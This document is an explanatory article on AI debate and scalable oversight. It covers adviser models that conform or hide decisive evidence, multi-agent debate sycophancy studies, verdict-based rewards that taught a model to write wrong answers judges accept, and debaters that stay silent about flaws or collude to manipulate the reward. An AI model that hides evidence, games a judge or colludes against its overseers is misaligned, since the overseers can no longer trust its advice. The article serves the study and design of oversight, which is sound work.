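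Letting advisers switch sides also has a drawback. They eventually agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer, even when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". An overseer who knew which model in each pair was more accurate, and always followed it, would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with any of the three procedures.

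### When forced disagreement helps

An adviser assigned to oppose an answer objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge can learn from the content of the objection but not from the fact that there is one. If a competent and honest critic was free to agree but objects, the objection itself is a sign that something may be wrong.

Forced opposition will usually lead a judge to reject more wrong answers and also more right ones. Let p be the share of proposed answers that are right. Let g be the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and h the rise in the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's accuracy then changes by

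(1 − p) × g − p × h.

Suppose an opponent leads the judge to reject 30 more of every 100 wrong answers and 10 more of every 100 right ones. Accuracy rises by 10 points if half of the proposed answers are right, but falls by 3.6 points if 84% are right. An experiment in which the proposed answer is wrong half the time can therefore make forced opposition look more useful than it would be with an adviser that is usually right.

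*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tests a similar setup. One debater defended the answer it would have chosen, and the other had to oppose it. The chosen answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judge caught far more of the wrong answers than when a lone adviser defended its own choice, but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones. On the reading tasks, where the chosen answer was right most often, overall accuracy was lower with the opponent. An overseer might accept lower accuracy if approving a bad software change would do much more harm than rejecting a good one.

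How often the overseer rejects a right answer depends largely on whether they can and do check the opponent's objections. If a code change has passed eight of its ten tests, the adviser assigned to oppose it can prove only two failures, which are too few to get it rejected. The opponent might instead claim, without providing a log, that the tests miss a rare timing fault. By following its instructions to oppose the change, it may then lead the overseer to reject sound code over a fault that doesn't exist.

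## When models concede, conform or argue weakly

An opposing adviser can mislead an overseer by giving up its objections too early, as well as by objecting to everything. In the ten-test case, suppose again that the overseer approves the change if at least 70% of the results shown are passes. The adviser for approval has shown the six passes, and the adviser for rejection can show the four failures. Their opposition could fail in four ways.

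| Behaviour | Example | Effect on the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding | The adviser for approval sees the logs of the four failures and agrees that the change should not go ahead | None, because the decisive evidence is already on show |
| Conforming | The adviser for rejection withdraws its objection because the other adviser disagrees | Sees only passes and approves |
| Arguing weakly | The adviser for rejection shows only two of the failures | Sees a pass rate of 75% and approves |
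| Refusing or hedging | The adviser for rejection declines to take a side | Hears one side only, but can tell that the other is missing |

An honest adviser should concede when the evidence is against it. This does no harm under the disclosure theorems, which require someone to correct the overseer's mistakes but don't require the advisers to keep arguing afterwards. Conforming removes the opposition that the theorems rely on, because the adviser who could correct the mistake stops trying. Weak arguing has the same effect only if it keeps evidence from the overseer, since the log of a failed test is equally strong evidence however badly the adviser argues.

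Conceding and conforming can look identical in a transcript, as both may end with "I agree". An adviser concedes when it changes its position because of the other side's evidence and reasons, and conforms when it does so merely because the other side disagreed. Either change can leave the adviser right or wrong, since a clever argument may be wrong and a majority may happen to be right.

Conforming may be sensible for an adviser whose only job is to give its best answer. Suppose three advisers are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If two of them disagree with the third, they have a 70% chance of being right, so the third should switch. But the overseer then hears three advisers agree and never learns that one had reached a different answer.

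### Group discussions without assigned sides

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but no model has a side to defend, and a majority vote usually decides the group's answer.

*Sycophancy* normally means a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, extended the term to agents that agree excessively with one another and put harmony ahead of their task. They had two or three agents, built on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds. They conclude that sycophancy makes groups less accurate than a single agent, but their figures are mixed. On commonsense questions, two Qwen agents scored 83.6%, compared with 85.5% for one alone.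 On harder exam questions, three Qwen agents scored 72.1%, compared with 66.5% for one alone.

Yao and colleagues also looked at disagreements in which at least one agent was right, and measured how often the agents failed to all agree on the right answer by the end. Pairs of agents failed 80% to 86% of the time on the common-sense questions. This counts pairs that still disagreed at the end as failures, but an overseer would much rather hear a lasting disagreement than a false consensus.

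Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. All ten groups did worse on common-sense questions after discussion, by 0.8 to 8 points. Seven did worse on general exam questions, but six did better on school mathematics. Agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

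These results don't show whether the other agents' opinions caused the damage. Models may change their answers whenever someone asks them to think again, and a long prompt may confuse them regardless of its content. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested both possibilities with ten copies of a small model, which answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the discussion condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning. In one control, each copy saw only its own previous answer, and in the other, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table shows the accuracy of the group's final vote.

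| Model | Task | Discussion | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Arithmetic | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Exam questions | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam questions | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

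Discussion never beat revising alone, although Llama's differences could be due to chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna offer three explanations, which apply to different models:

- **Conformity.** On the exam questions, Qwen agents adopted the group's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. This figure includes cases in which that answer was right.
- **Fragility.** Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their right answers in arithmetic, but they also agreed with each other *less* than when they worked alone. Conformity would have had the opposite effect, so the extra text itself may have thrown them off.
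- **Voting.** In 53% of the arithmetic discussions, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer at the end, but the vote was right in only 20.7%.

Part of Ministral's poor performance may be an artefact of the limit on reply length. With a limit of 350 tokens (short pieces of text), 82.2% of its replies to the exam questions were unusable because they were cut off before they gave an answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for those questions but kept it at 350 tokens for arithmetic.

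Newer models seem to give up fewer right answers during discussion. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a model discuss exam questions and counted how often a majority for the right answer turned into a majority for a wrong one. This happened to 8.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's right majorities and 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, even though the two models changed their answers about equally often. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini each lost a right majority only once in 200 discussions.

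Models that reason at length before answering still switched from right answers to wrong ones and from wrong to right. At medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b lost 33 of 1,491 right majorities and corrected 49 of 402 wrong ones. Unlike Bertalanič and Fortuna, Li and colleagues found that discussion produced more right answers than private revision in all eleven settings with reasoning models. This was partly because private revision left more ties.

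### Persuaded or outnumbered?

Counting changed answers doesn't show whether an agent conceded or conformed. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two. It used exam questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed, which gave 5,200 individual answers. The copies changed 37% of these when asked to reconsider without seeing any other copy's answer.

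Of the 3,277 answers that remained after this check, 960 changed to another copy's answer when the copy saw the others' answers but not their reasons, which is the closest match to conforming. Of these, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. Another 487 answers changed only when the copy could also read the others' reasons, which looks more like conceding. These changes were no better, with 146 going from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong, so an adviser that responds to reasons can still be persuaded by bad ones.

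Text that merely resembles reasoning can be enough to make a model adopt a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it another agent's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time. The figure rose to 78% when the answer came with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and to 87% when it came with plausible but wrong reasoning about the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, adopted the same wrong answers 20% of the time when they were bare. Generic text lowered that to 12%, but plausible reasoning still raised it to 37%.

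An agent's own explanation is a poor guide to why it changed its mind. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) made models answer right after reading the other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. In the cases where Qwen3.5-9B eventually changed its answer, it already gave the new answer at this early stage 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. This doesn't prove that it conformed, because it may have found the other agents' arguments convincing as it read them. But the explanation it wrote afterwards often came too late to have caused the change.

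A model that gives in may still have the information it needs to object. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%.

Ni and Zou then looked for the unstated step, which in this example is Spain, using a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. They could clearly detect the step in every model except Llama, even when the model had given in. They do not call this a belief, because a model could work out "Spain" from the question without holding any view on the answer. Still, agreement between advisers may hide a disagreement that one of them could have explained.

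*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) finds that some models give in even when they are certain, while others give in more often the less certain they are. The second pattern is closer to what an honest adviser would do.

### Trying to keep disagreement alive

The worst result for an overseer is a unanimous mistake, because no adviser is left to point it out. Batra and colleagues found that discussion produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone did, even though it was slightly more accurate than the initial majority vote.

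Researchers have tried several instructions to stop agents from abandoning right answers, with little success. Wynn and colleagues told each agent that it would receive a fixed payoff for every right answer and should maximise its total. Agents were not significantly less likely to abandon right answers, and in many cases they did so more often. This is weak evidence about real incentives, because the payoff existed only in the prompt and did not affect the model's training. Even an agent trying to earn the payoff would switch if it thought the others were probably right.

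Yao and colleagues gave agents personalities on an eight-step scale from "troublemaker", who thinks independently and is willing to disagree, to "peacemaker", who puts agreement first. Two Qwen agents did worst on the common-sense questions when both were peacemakers, scoring 82.0%. Their best combination scored 83.9%, barely more than the 83.6% they scored without personality instructions. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent did best when both were troublemakers, scoring 82.1% compared with 81.0% without instructions. These are the best of 45 and 81 combinations respectively, so the gains may be partly luck.

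More independence also means fewer corrections. When Hao and colleagues prompted the agents most likely to switch answers to be more independent, changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points and changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy did not measurably change. Li and colleagues calculated that, across 6,525 discussions, always keeping the group's initial majority answer would have prevented 251 changes from right to wrong and 804 from wrong to right.

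An overseer can avoid this trade-off by recording each adviser's first answer before letting the advisers discuss it. Keeping that answer visible to the adviser may also help. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's earlier answer from it, the model gave in on 89% of questions, up from 8%.

### Advisers who can't change sides

These figures don't apply directly to advisers with assigned sides. In the group discussions, the agents were trying to find the best answer, so changing their minds was part of the task, and they generally all had the same information. An adviser with an assigned side usually has instructions never to concede and may hold evidence that the judge lacks.

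The results are more relevant to designs that let advisers agree, such as Elasky and colleagues' design, in which a critic could endorse a solution, or Jiang and colleagues', in which advisers could switch sides. When sides are fixed, a tendency to give in would have to show up as weaker arguments or missing evidence, which counts of changed answers can't detect. Debaters may also reinterpret their claims until they no longer disagree, so Carro and colleagues' experiment with human judges required the debaters to make incompatible assumptions.

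Assigning advisers fixed sides also prevents honest concessions. The adviser assigned to argue for approval must keep doing so even after it has seen the four failed tests. Rewarding debaters for winning the judge's verdict discourages concessions too, because a debater that concedes loses.

Outright refusal seems to be rare, at least on harmless topics. In an experiment in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), a Qwen model had to argue, for example, that space colonisation should take priority over deep-sea exploration, or that astrology has real effects on people. In fewer than 1% of conversations, it failed to defend its position at the start. A model might refuse more often if it were assigned to defend something dangerous.

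### Arguing against one's own view

A model may also defend its side less well when it holds the opposite view. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They asked four models 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a judge has to decide whether to take a large bribe and let a defendant go. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently across rewordings, and treated these answers as the models' beliefs.

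In one experiment, researchers described the judge to a model before a debate as someone likely to disagree with it, then asked which side it wanted to defend. All four models tested frequently chose the side that this judge seemed to favour. Without the description, they rarely departed from their own views. The models may have been choosing tactically rather than conforming, since they were instructed to convince the judge. But this behaviour is a problem for any design in which advisers choose their own positions, because if both choose the overseer's existing view, nobody argues against the overseer's prejudices.

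Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates under instructions to be objective, and every model was more persuasive when it defended its own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against that model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, which may lead to more elaborate arguments. The judge's own opinions could also explain both findings. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, even with different debaters. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared the debaters' view that a judge shouldn't take bribes, that side would usually win even with worse arguments. It is therefore unclear whether models argue worse against their own views, or whether the same would happen with human judges.

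### When both advisers hold the same belief

Two copies of the same model will usually hold the same belief, so assigning them opposite sides makes one of them argue against it. If the copy arguing for the shared belief has an advantage, the debate favours the model's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right.

Suppose the model believes the right answer on a share q of questions, and the side it believes wins a share w of the debates. If nothing else affects who wins, the judge is right with probability

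q × w + (1 − q) × (1 − w).

If q is 80% and w is 70%, the judge is right 62% of the time. The overseer would do better to ask for the model's own opinion and accept it, since that opinion is right 80% of the time. Debate is useful only if the truth has an advantage of its own, for example if the adviser with the right answer can show evidence that the judge can check.

A belief that both advisers share does the least harm when they already have evidence against it. An adviser that thinks a software change is fine can still hand over the logs of four failed tests if its job is to argue for rejection. But if the advisers have to decide what to investigate, and both believe that a timing fault is impossible, neither may think of testing for one. A developer could measure the effect of shared beliefs by checking how often the judge reaches the right answer after a debate, using only questions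 that the model gets wrong on its own.

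## Paying advisers by the verdict or by correctness

Whoever trains two AI advisers chooses what to reward them for, and that choice may shape their behaviour more than the sides they are told to argue. A *verdict reward* depends on the judge's decision. For example, an adviser who argued for a software change earns it if the judge approves the change. A *correctness reward* depends on whether the advice later proves correct, for example whether the change runs for a month without a failure.

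A developer can reward advisers by the verdict on any question a judge can form an opinion about. To reward them for correctness, the developer has to find out the right answer. School mathematics has answer keys, and a weather forecast can be checked the next day, but nobody may ever learn whether a rejected change would have worked.

Two advisers rewarded for opposite verdicts have an incentive to push for opposite decisions. If both are rewarded for correctness instead, their incentives align with the overseer's, so the overseer would have little need to give them opposed interests.

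### One agent or two advocates

Most US courts don't let expert witnesses take a fee that depends on the verdict. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason for paying people in just this way. Their concern was with getting people to look for evidence, where the disclosure theorems mostly assume that the advisers already have it. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model, which works roughly as follows for an overseer who splits a budget equally between teams A and B:

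1. The overseer can move money to team A, move money to team B or keep the equal split.
2. There may be evidence that team A needs more, and separate evidence that team B does. Looking for either costs effort and succeeds with probability 0.5.
3. If the overseer sees evidence for only one team, that team gets the money. If there is evidence for both or for neither, the equal split stays.
4. The overseer can pay only for decisions, because a decision is easier to verify than the information behind it.

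Suppose one agent earns a fee of 1 if any money moves. After one search, the chance of a move is 0.5. After two searches, money moves only if exactly one succeeds. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the second search adds nothing to the agent's expected fee. If each search succeeded with probability 0.7, a second search would lower the chance of a fee from 0.7 to 0.42. Paying the agent for an equal split as well wouldn't help, because it could earn that payment by doing nothing.

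Now suppose that two advocates each earn 1 if the money moves to their own team. If team B's advocate searches, team A's advocate earns nothing unless it searches too. If it does, it wins when its own search succeeds and its rival's fails, which has a probability of 0.25. The same is true for team B's advocate. A fee of four times the cost of a search is therefore just enough to make both of them search, and each then earns on average what its search costs.

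This assumes that nobody can hide what they find. A single agent who could hide evidence *would* search twice, because at least one search succeeds 75% of the time. In the 25% of cases where the agent found evidence for both teams, it would show only one result, and the overseer would move money that should have stayed where it was.

A correctness reward would also lead a single agent to do both searches. Suppose that evidence exists for each team with probability 0.5, and that a search always finds it if it exists.

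| Searches by the single agent | Chance that money moves | Chance that the decision is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent who earned 1 for a right decision would gain 0.5 from the second search. The case for advocates therefore depends on the overseer being unable to tell, even later, whether the decision was right, and also being unable to pay for each piece of evidence. An AI developer may have more freedom than an employer writing a contract, since a training reward can depend on anything the developer can score, but the developer still needs a way to recognise which evidence matters.

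### A check on the overseer, and what it costs

Dewatripont and Tirole also argued that advocates check a decision-maker's abuses in both directions, as Iossa and Palumbo (2002) explain in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*. If the overseer moves money to team A without good reason, team B's advocate loses a fee and will object. A single agent who earns a fee for any move has no reason to object. The same should hold for honest mistakes, which are probably more common than abuse when a language model is the judge.

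The drawback of this check is that advocates hide evidence that hurts them. In Iossa and Palumbo's own model, two people each find decisive evidence with some probability, say 50%. If both work for a neutral investigation, the decision-maker gets no evidence only when both fail, which is 25% of the time. If they are opposing parties, the one whom the evidence hurts stays silent, so the decision-maker gets nothing whenever the other fails to find it, which is 50% of the time. Iossa and Palumbo conclude that a neutral investigator is better if nobody can appeal. Opposing parties can be better when the decision-maker has a lot of discretion, because a party who knows that its rival hides evidence has more reason to appeal.

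Paying advisers by the verdict also rewards anything that sways the judge, not only evidence. In *The Law and Economics of Lawyers*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied former judges in China who became lawyers. Their clients' win rates were 8 to 23% higher in otherwise identical lawsuits, and the pattern across courts suggested that both the lawyers' contacts and their skill contributed.

Advocates can also be expensive. Beniers and colleagues show that advocates earn *rents*, the economists' term for pay beyond the cost of the work, when evidence can turn up at different times. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates earn no rents, and Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, finds that agents who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones.

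Suppose each advocate can search twice. The first search succeeds with probability 0.5, and a second search after a failure succeeds with probability one third. If team A's advocate finds evidence early, team B's advocate can at best achieve an equal split, and will stop looking unless that pays something. To keep both searching, the overseer has to pay each of them three times the cost of a search for an equal split and six times that cost for a win. On average, each advocate then earns three times the cost of a search and spends 1.5 times that cost on searching.

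Letting the advocates search one after the other reduces these rents, because the overseer can set the second advocate's fee after seeing what the first found. But the decision then takes longer, or each side gets less time to search.

### Splitting the reward between two models

A training reward isn't money, so a developer has little reason to worry about rents. The pay schedule that Beniers and colleagues arrive at is still interesting because AI debate uses the same one. A win pays 6, a draw 3 and a loss nothing, so the two advocates' payments always add up to 6.

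In debate training, the judge's verdict determines the rewards, with one model receiving r and the other 1 − r. The number r can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the judge's confidence in the first model's side, or that side's share of the votes, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. In the budget example, a successful search turns either a loss into a draw or a draw into a win, and each change is worth 0.5. A search that succeeds half the time is therefore worth 0.25, whatever the rival has found. Under Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme, a search is also worth 0.25 on average, but nothing once the rival has found its evidence.

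Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a version in which each debater answers with a number and then reveals facts to the judge. If a₁ and a₂ are the answers and f is the judge's final belief, the first debater's reward is

|f − a₂| − |f − a₁|

and the second debater's is the same number with the opposite sign. If the answers are 0.8 and 0.3 and the judge ends up at 0.7, the first debater gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the second gets −0.3.

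A zero-sum reward doesn't guarantee a right verdict, even if nobody can lie about the facts. Suppose a change is safe only if it passes all ten of its checks, the judge thinks each check has an even chance of passing, and each debater can reveal five facts. The change has passed all ten. One debater says it is safe and reveals five passes. The other says it is unsafe and reveals five irrelevant facts. The judge now puts the chance that the other five checks also passed at 1 in 32, so the wrong answer wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that this can't happen if each debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact. They also suggest treating it as a warning sign if the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order.

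### Whether the rewards have to be zero-sum

Kovařík argues in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that many sensible-looking changes to the reward are likely to break debate when its purpose is to help a person find flaws in an AI system's proposals. Examples include rewarding both models when both give good answers and penalising both when the debate leaves the judge confused.

His example is a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. Suppose the debater has a 50% chance of winning without mentioning the flaw, and a 55% chance if they mention it and the judge isn't confused.

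| If the judge is confused | Expected reward for staying silent | Expected reward for pointing out the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw worth 0.5 to each | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Both debaters get nothing | 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

Under the second rule, the debater does better by not telling the judge about a fatal flaw. More generally, when the total reward can vary, each debater has to weigh exposing the other against keeping the total high. Kovařík suggests imagining the debaters as "greedy and super-smart humans" and being wary of any change that would give them a conflict of interest.

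One commenter replied that the harder problem is making the models truly opposed. In training, one model's win might always involve a person pressing a button and current flowing through a wire. That model might come to aim for the button press, and the other for no current. The two could then work together to persuade the person to cut the wire and press the button, which both would count as a win. Even models with exactly opposite goals could cooperate if they held different beliefs. If one person wants you fed and thinks a sweet is chocolate, and another wants you dead and thinks it is poison, both will encourage you to eat it.

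Kovařík accepted the point about beliefs but expected it to matter little if the debaters are copies of one model. He considered the button a real problem, but one that a developer would also face with a single AI system and should solve separately. He was making the narrower claim that a reward that isn't zero-sum gives the models something to cooperate on, even if both care only about the judge's verdict.

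The numbers in his example support this, but they don't show that every shared penalty does harm. The penalty in his example is for confusion, which exposing a flaw makes more likely. Elasky and colleagues proposed penalising both advisers when they agree on a wrong answer. That reward isn't zero-sum either, but it gives each adviser a further reason to expose flaws, because doing so makes such agreement less likely. It is partly a correctness reward, since someone has to know which answers are wrong to apply it.

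### Verdict pay with no rival

A developer could also reward a single model for the judge's approval, without an opponent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and the same model, acting as judge without the answer key, accepted or rejected them. Training then rewarded the accepted answers. Zhou used the answer key only to check separately whether the answers were correct.

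After two rounds, the judge's approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. The model had become better at writing wrong answers that the judge would accept, with the share accepted rising from 65% to 91%.

In a control run, Zhou used the same training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's approval then stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by about three percentage points. The result makes it fairly clear that the verdict reward caused the inflation. It also shows that a correctness reward alone doesn't produce a capable adviser.

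Several obvious remedies failed. A larger judge, Qwen3-14B, still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of three models from different developers accepted 55%, even though all three had to approve an answer. When Zhou used a panel's approval as the training reward, the model learned to produce answers that all three members approved.

Making the judge write down its own answer *before* comparing it with the one under review worked much better. It then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% in a smaller sample when it was told to recompute the answer. When Zhou trained with rewards from a judge that had to solve the problem first, the inflation did not appear. But a judge that can do this is in effect supplying a correctness reward. The Qwen judge could solve 93% of these problems on its own, whereas an overseer usually consults an adviser about questions they can't answer.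 On programming problems, committing to an answer first made the weakest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

The size of the effect also depends on how often the model is wrong, because approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning at length. When the model could reason first, approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, three of five training runs showed inflation and two did not.

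Zhou notes that debate is a separate case, because a rival might expose the errors. The experiment doesn't test that, but it does show how persuasive the errors facing a rival could be, since the unopposed model's mistakes also convinced judges that had played no part in its training.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Paying for correctness is simple when an adviser gives a yes-or-no answer that somebody later checks. But the overseer often wants to know how sure the adviser is. A *scoring rule* pays an adviser according to their forecast and what then happens. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) calls the rule *proper* if an adviser does best by reporting what they really believe.

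The best-known example is the quadratic rule. If p is the forecast probability that a change will work, and y is 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, the adviser earns

1 − (y − p)².

Suppose the adviser believes the chance is 60%. The table compares its average pay under this rule and under a simpler one, which pays an amount equal to the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome.

| Forecast | Quadratic rule | Simpler rule |
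|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The simpler rule looks fair but pays the adviser to claim certainty. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast earns the most.

A proper rule may still pay too little to make research worthwhile. An adviser who knows nothing and reports 50% earns 0.75. Running a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time would raise the adviser's average pay to 0.84. If the test costs more than 0.09, the adviser will skip it and honestly report 50%. The overseer can raise all the payments or choose a different proper rule, since some reward research much more than others.

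The quadratic rule also fails with advisers who dislike risk. An adviser who valued each payment at its square root and believed a claim was 60% likely to be true would report about 57%, because a forecast closer to 50% makes the payments less variable. This is probably a smaller concern with AI advisers, since training usually aims for the highest average reward.

Advisers mostly write reports, and a probability is only part of what the overseer needs. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) scores written reviews by reducing them to ratings, such as how correct and how clear a proof is, and comparing these with the true values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that scoring rules compare a forecaster's full set of probabilities with the true outcome, which is different from getting a model to state facts honestly. An adviser can also correctly report a 40% chance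 of success without showing the overseer any of the failed tests. Rewarding correctness gives the adviser no reason to hide those tests, but no particular reason to show them either.

### Advice that decides whether anyone learns the truth

If the overseer rejects a change, nobody sees how it would have performed in use, so the adviser can affect whether its own forecast ever gets scored.

Suppose the overseer approves any change with at least a 70% forecast chance of working and pays a flat 0.70 for advice that leads to rejection. An adviser who believes the chance is 60% earns 0.70 by saying so. The adviser can instead claim 70%, get the change approved and earn 0.75 on average under the quadratic rule. The overseer then approves a change that should have been rejected, although the rule would be proper if every change went ahead.

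A flat payment of 0.79 would fix this, because an adviser would then gain from approval only if the chance really was above 70%. But every forecast below 70% would earn the same 0.79, so the adviser would have no reason to distinguish a 60% chance from a 10% one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows more generally that a rule can remove the incentive to distort the decision, but can't strictly reward accuracy about actions that nobody takes.

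The flat payment also makes it expensive to pay for correctness. Gromb and Martimort (2007), in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise*, work out the cheapest contract for an expert who could guess instead of investigating. Suppose a project has an even chance of success, and an investigation costs 1 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. The expert must then earn about 6.7 when a recommended project succeeds and 3.3 for advising against one. This averages 4.3, more than four times the cost of the investigation.

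If one expert has to make two such investigations, the rent more than doubles, because the expert might lose the reward if the second finding contradicts the first. Correctness pay can therefore discourage a second search, much as verdict pay does. It is cheaper to hire two experts and pay each only if the outcome confirms their report and the other expert agrees. This works badly if the experts can coordinate their reports, and two copies of one model might give matching reports even without coordinating.

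### Auditing a random sample

A developer can combine the two schemes by basing rewards on the verdict in every case and also checking the truth in a few. Suppose hiding failed tests raises an adviser's chance of winning the verdict by 40 percentage points, and a win is worth 1. If the developer audits 5% of cases and an audit always finds hidden tests, hiding them lowers the adviser's expected reward once the penalty for being caught exceeds 0.4 ÷ 0.05, which is 8. If an audit finds them only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 16.

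Which cases the developer audits matters as much as how many. If the developer audits only cases that look suspicious, training will favour advisers who don't look suspicious. If the developer learns the truth only about approved changes, advice that wrongly led to rejection is never penalised. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) states the general requirement that the adviser's own report must not influence the outcome the developer uses to score that report. A developer could meet this requirement by picking one change in twenty at random before anyone reads the advice, and running those changes in a test environment whatever the overseer decides. A proper scoring rule would then work for all the audited cases, including rejected changes.

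Audits are weakest against rare behaviour. If a model hides evidence in 2% of cases and 5% of cases are audited, it would be penalised about once in every 1,000 cases, but could gain from hiding evidence in 20 of them. Zhou's experiment compared training on the judge's verdict with training on the answer key, so it is unknown how much auditing a small share of cases would have limited the inflation.

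The developer also has to decide whether one adviser's penalty goes to the other. Transferring it keeps the rewards zero-sum, but the transfers cancel out when both advisers are penalized. In the example of the faulty test machine, both might stay silent about the fault because neither wants the decision postponed. An audit would penalize both, and neither would end up losing anything. If the penalty went to neither adviser, each would have a reason to mention the machine. The rewards would no longer be zero-sum, but a random audit avoids the problem in Kovařík's example, because confusing the judge doesn't trigger the penalty.

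## Rewarding an adviser for exposing what its rival left out

A random audit finds hidden evidence only in the cases the developer checks. A rival adviser is present in every case, so the developer could offer it a *bounty*, an extra reward for showing the overseer evidence that the other adviser had and withheld.

### What counts as a material omission

An adviser makes a *material omission* when it withholds evidence that would change the overseer's decision. In the ten-test case, an adviser does this by showing the six passes and hiding the four failures. Rewarding its rival for exposing omissions does not address other faults in a report, which need separate remedies.

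| Fault | Example | Should the rival earn a bounty? |
|---|---|---|
| Material omission | The adviser hides four failed tests | Yes |
| False statement | The adviser reports a failed test as a pass | Not this one, because the test log already contradicts the adviser |
| Irrelevant detail left out | The adviser doesn't mention which computer ran the tests | No, because the decision stays the same |
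| Evidence nobody found | Neither adviser tested for a timing fault | No, because nobody withheld anything |

The developer has to apply this definition to all the withheld results together. Suppose again that the overseer approves if at least 70% of the results shown are passes. Adding one failure to the six passes gives a pass rate of 86%, and adding two gives 75%, so the overseer still approves. Adding three gives 67%, which changes the decision. If the developer checked separately whether each failure would reverse the decision, the bounty would pay nothing for any of them.

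Somebody also has to decide what "would change the decision" means. If the bounty depends on whether the judge changes its verdict, it becomes another reward for influencing the verdict, and a critic can earn it by making a trivial gap sound alarming. A developer could instead show a fresh judge the withheld logs without the critic's commentary.

Rewarding a critic based on the judge's verdict may still miss real omissions, because judges sometimes disregard evidence they have seen. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In most cases where they wrongly gave a one-sided verdict, they had listed the counterevidence themselves, though two open-weight models had done so in only 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such cases. With such a judge, a critic could expose a decisive fact and receive no reward. Where a clear rule exists, such as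 requiring seven passes out of ten, it is safer to apply that rule to the full evidence.

### When a rival has no other reason to speak

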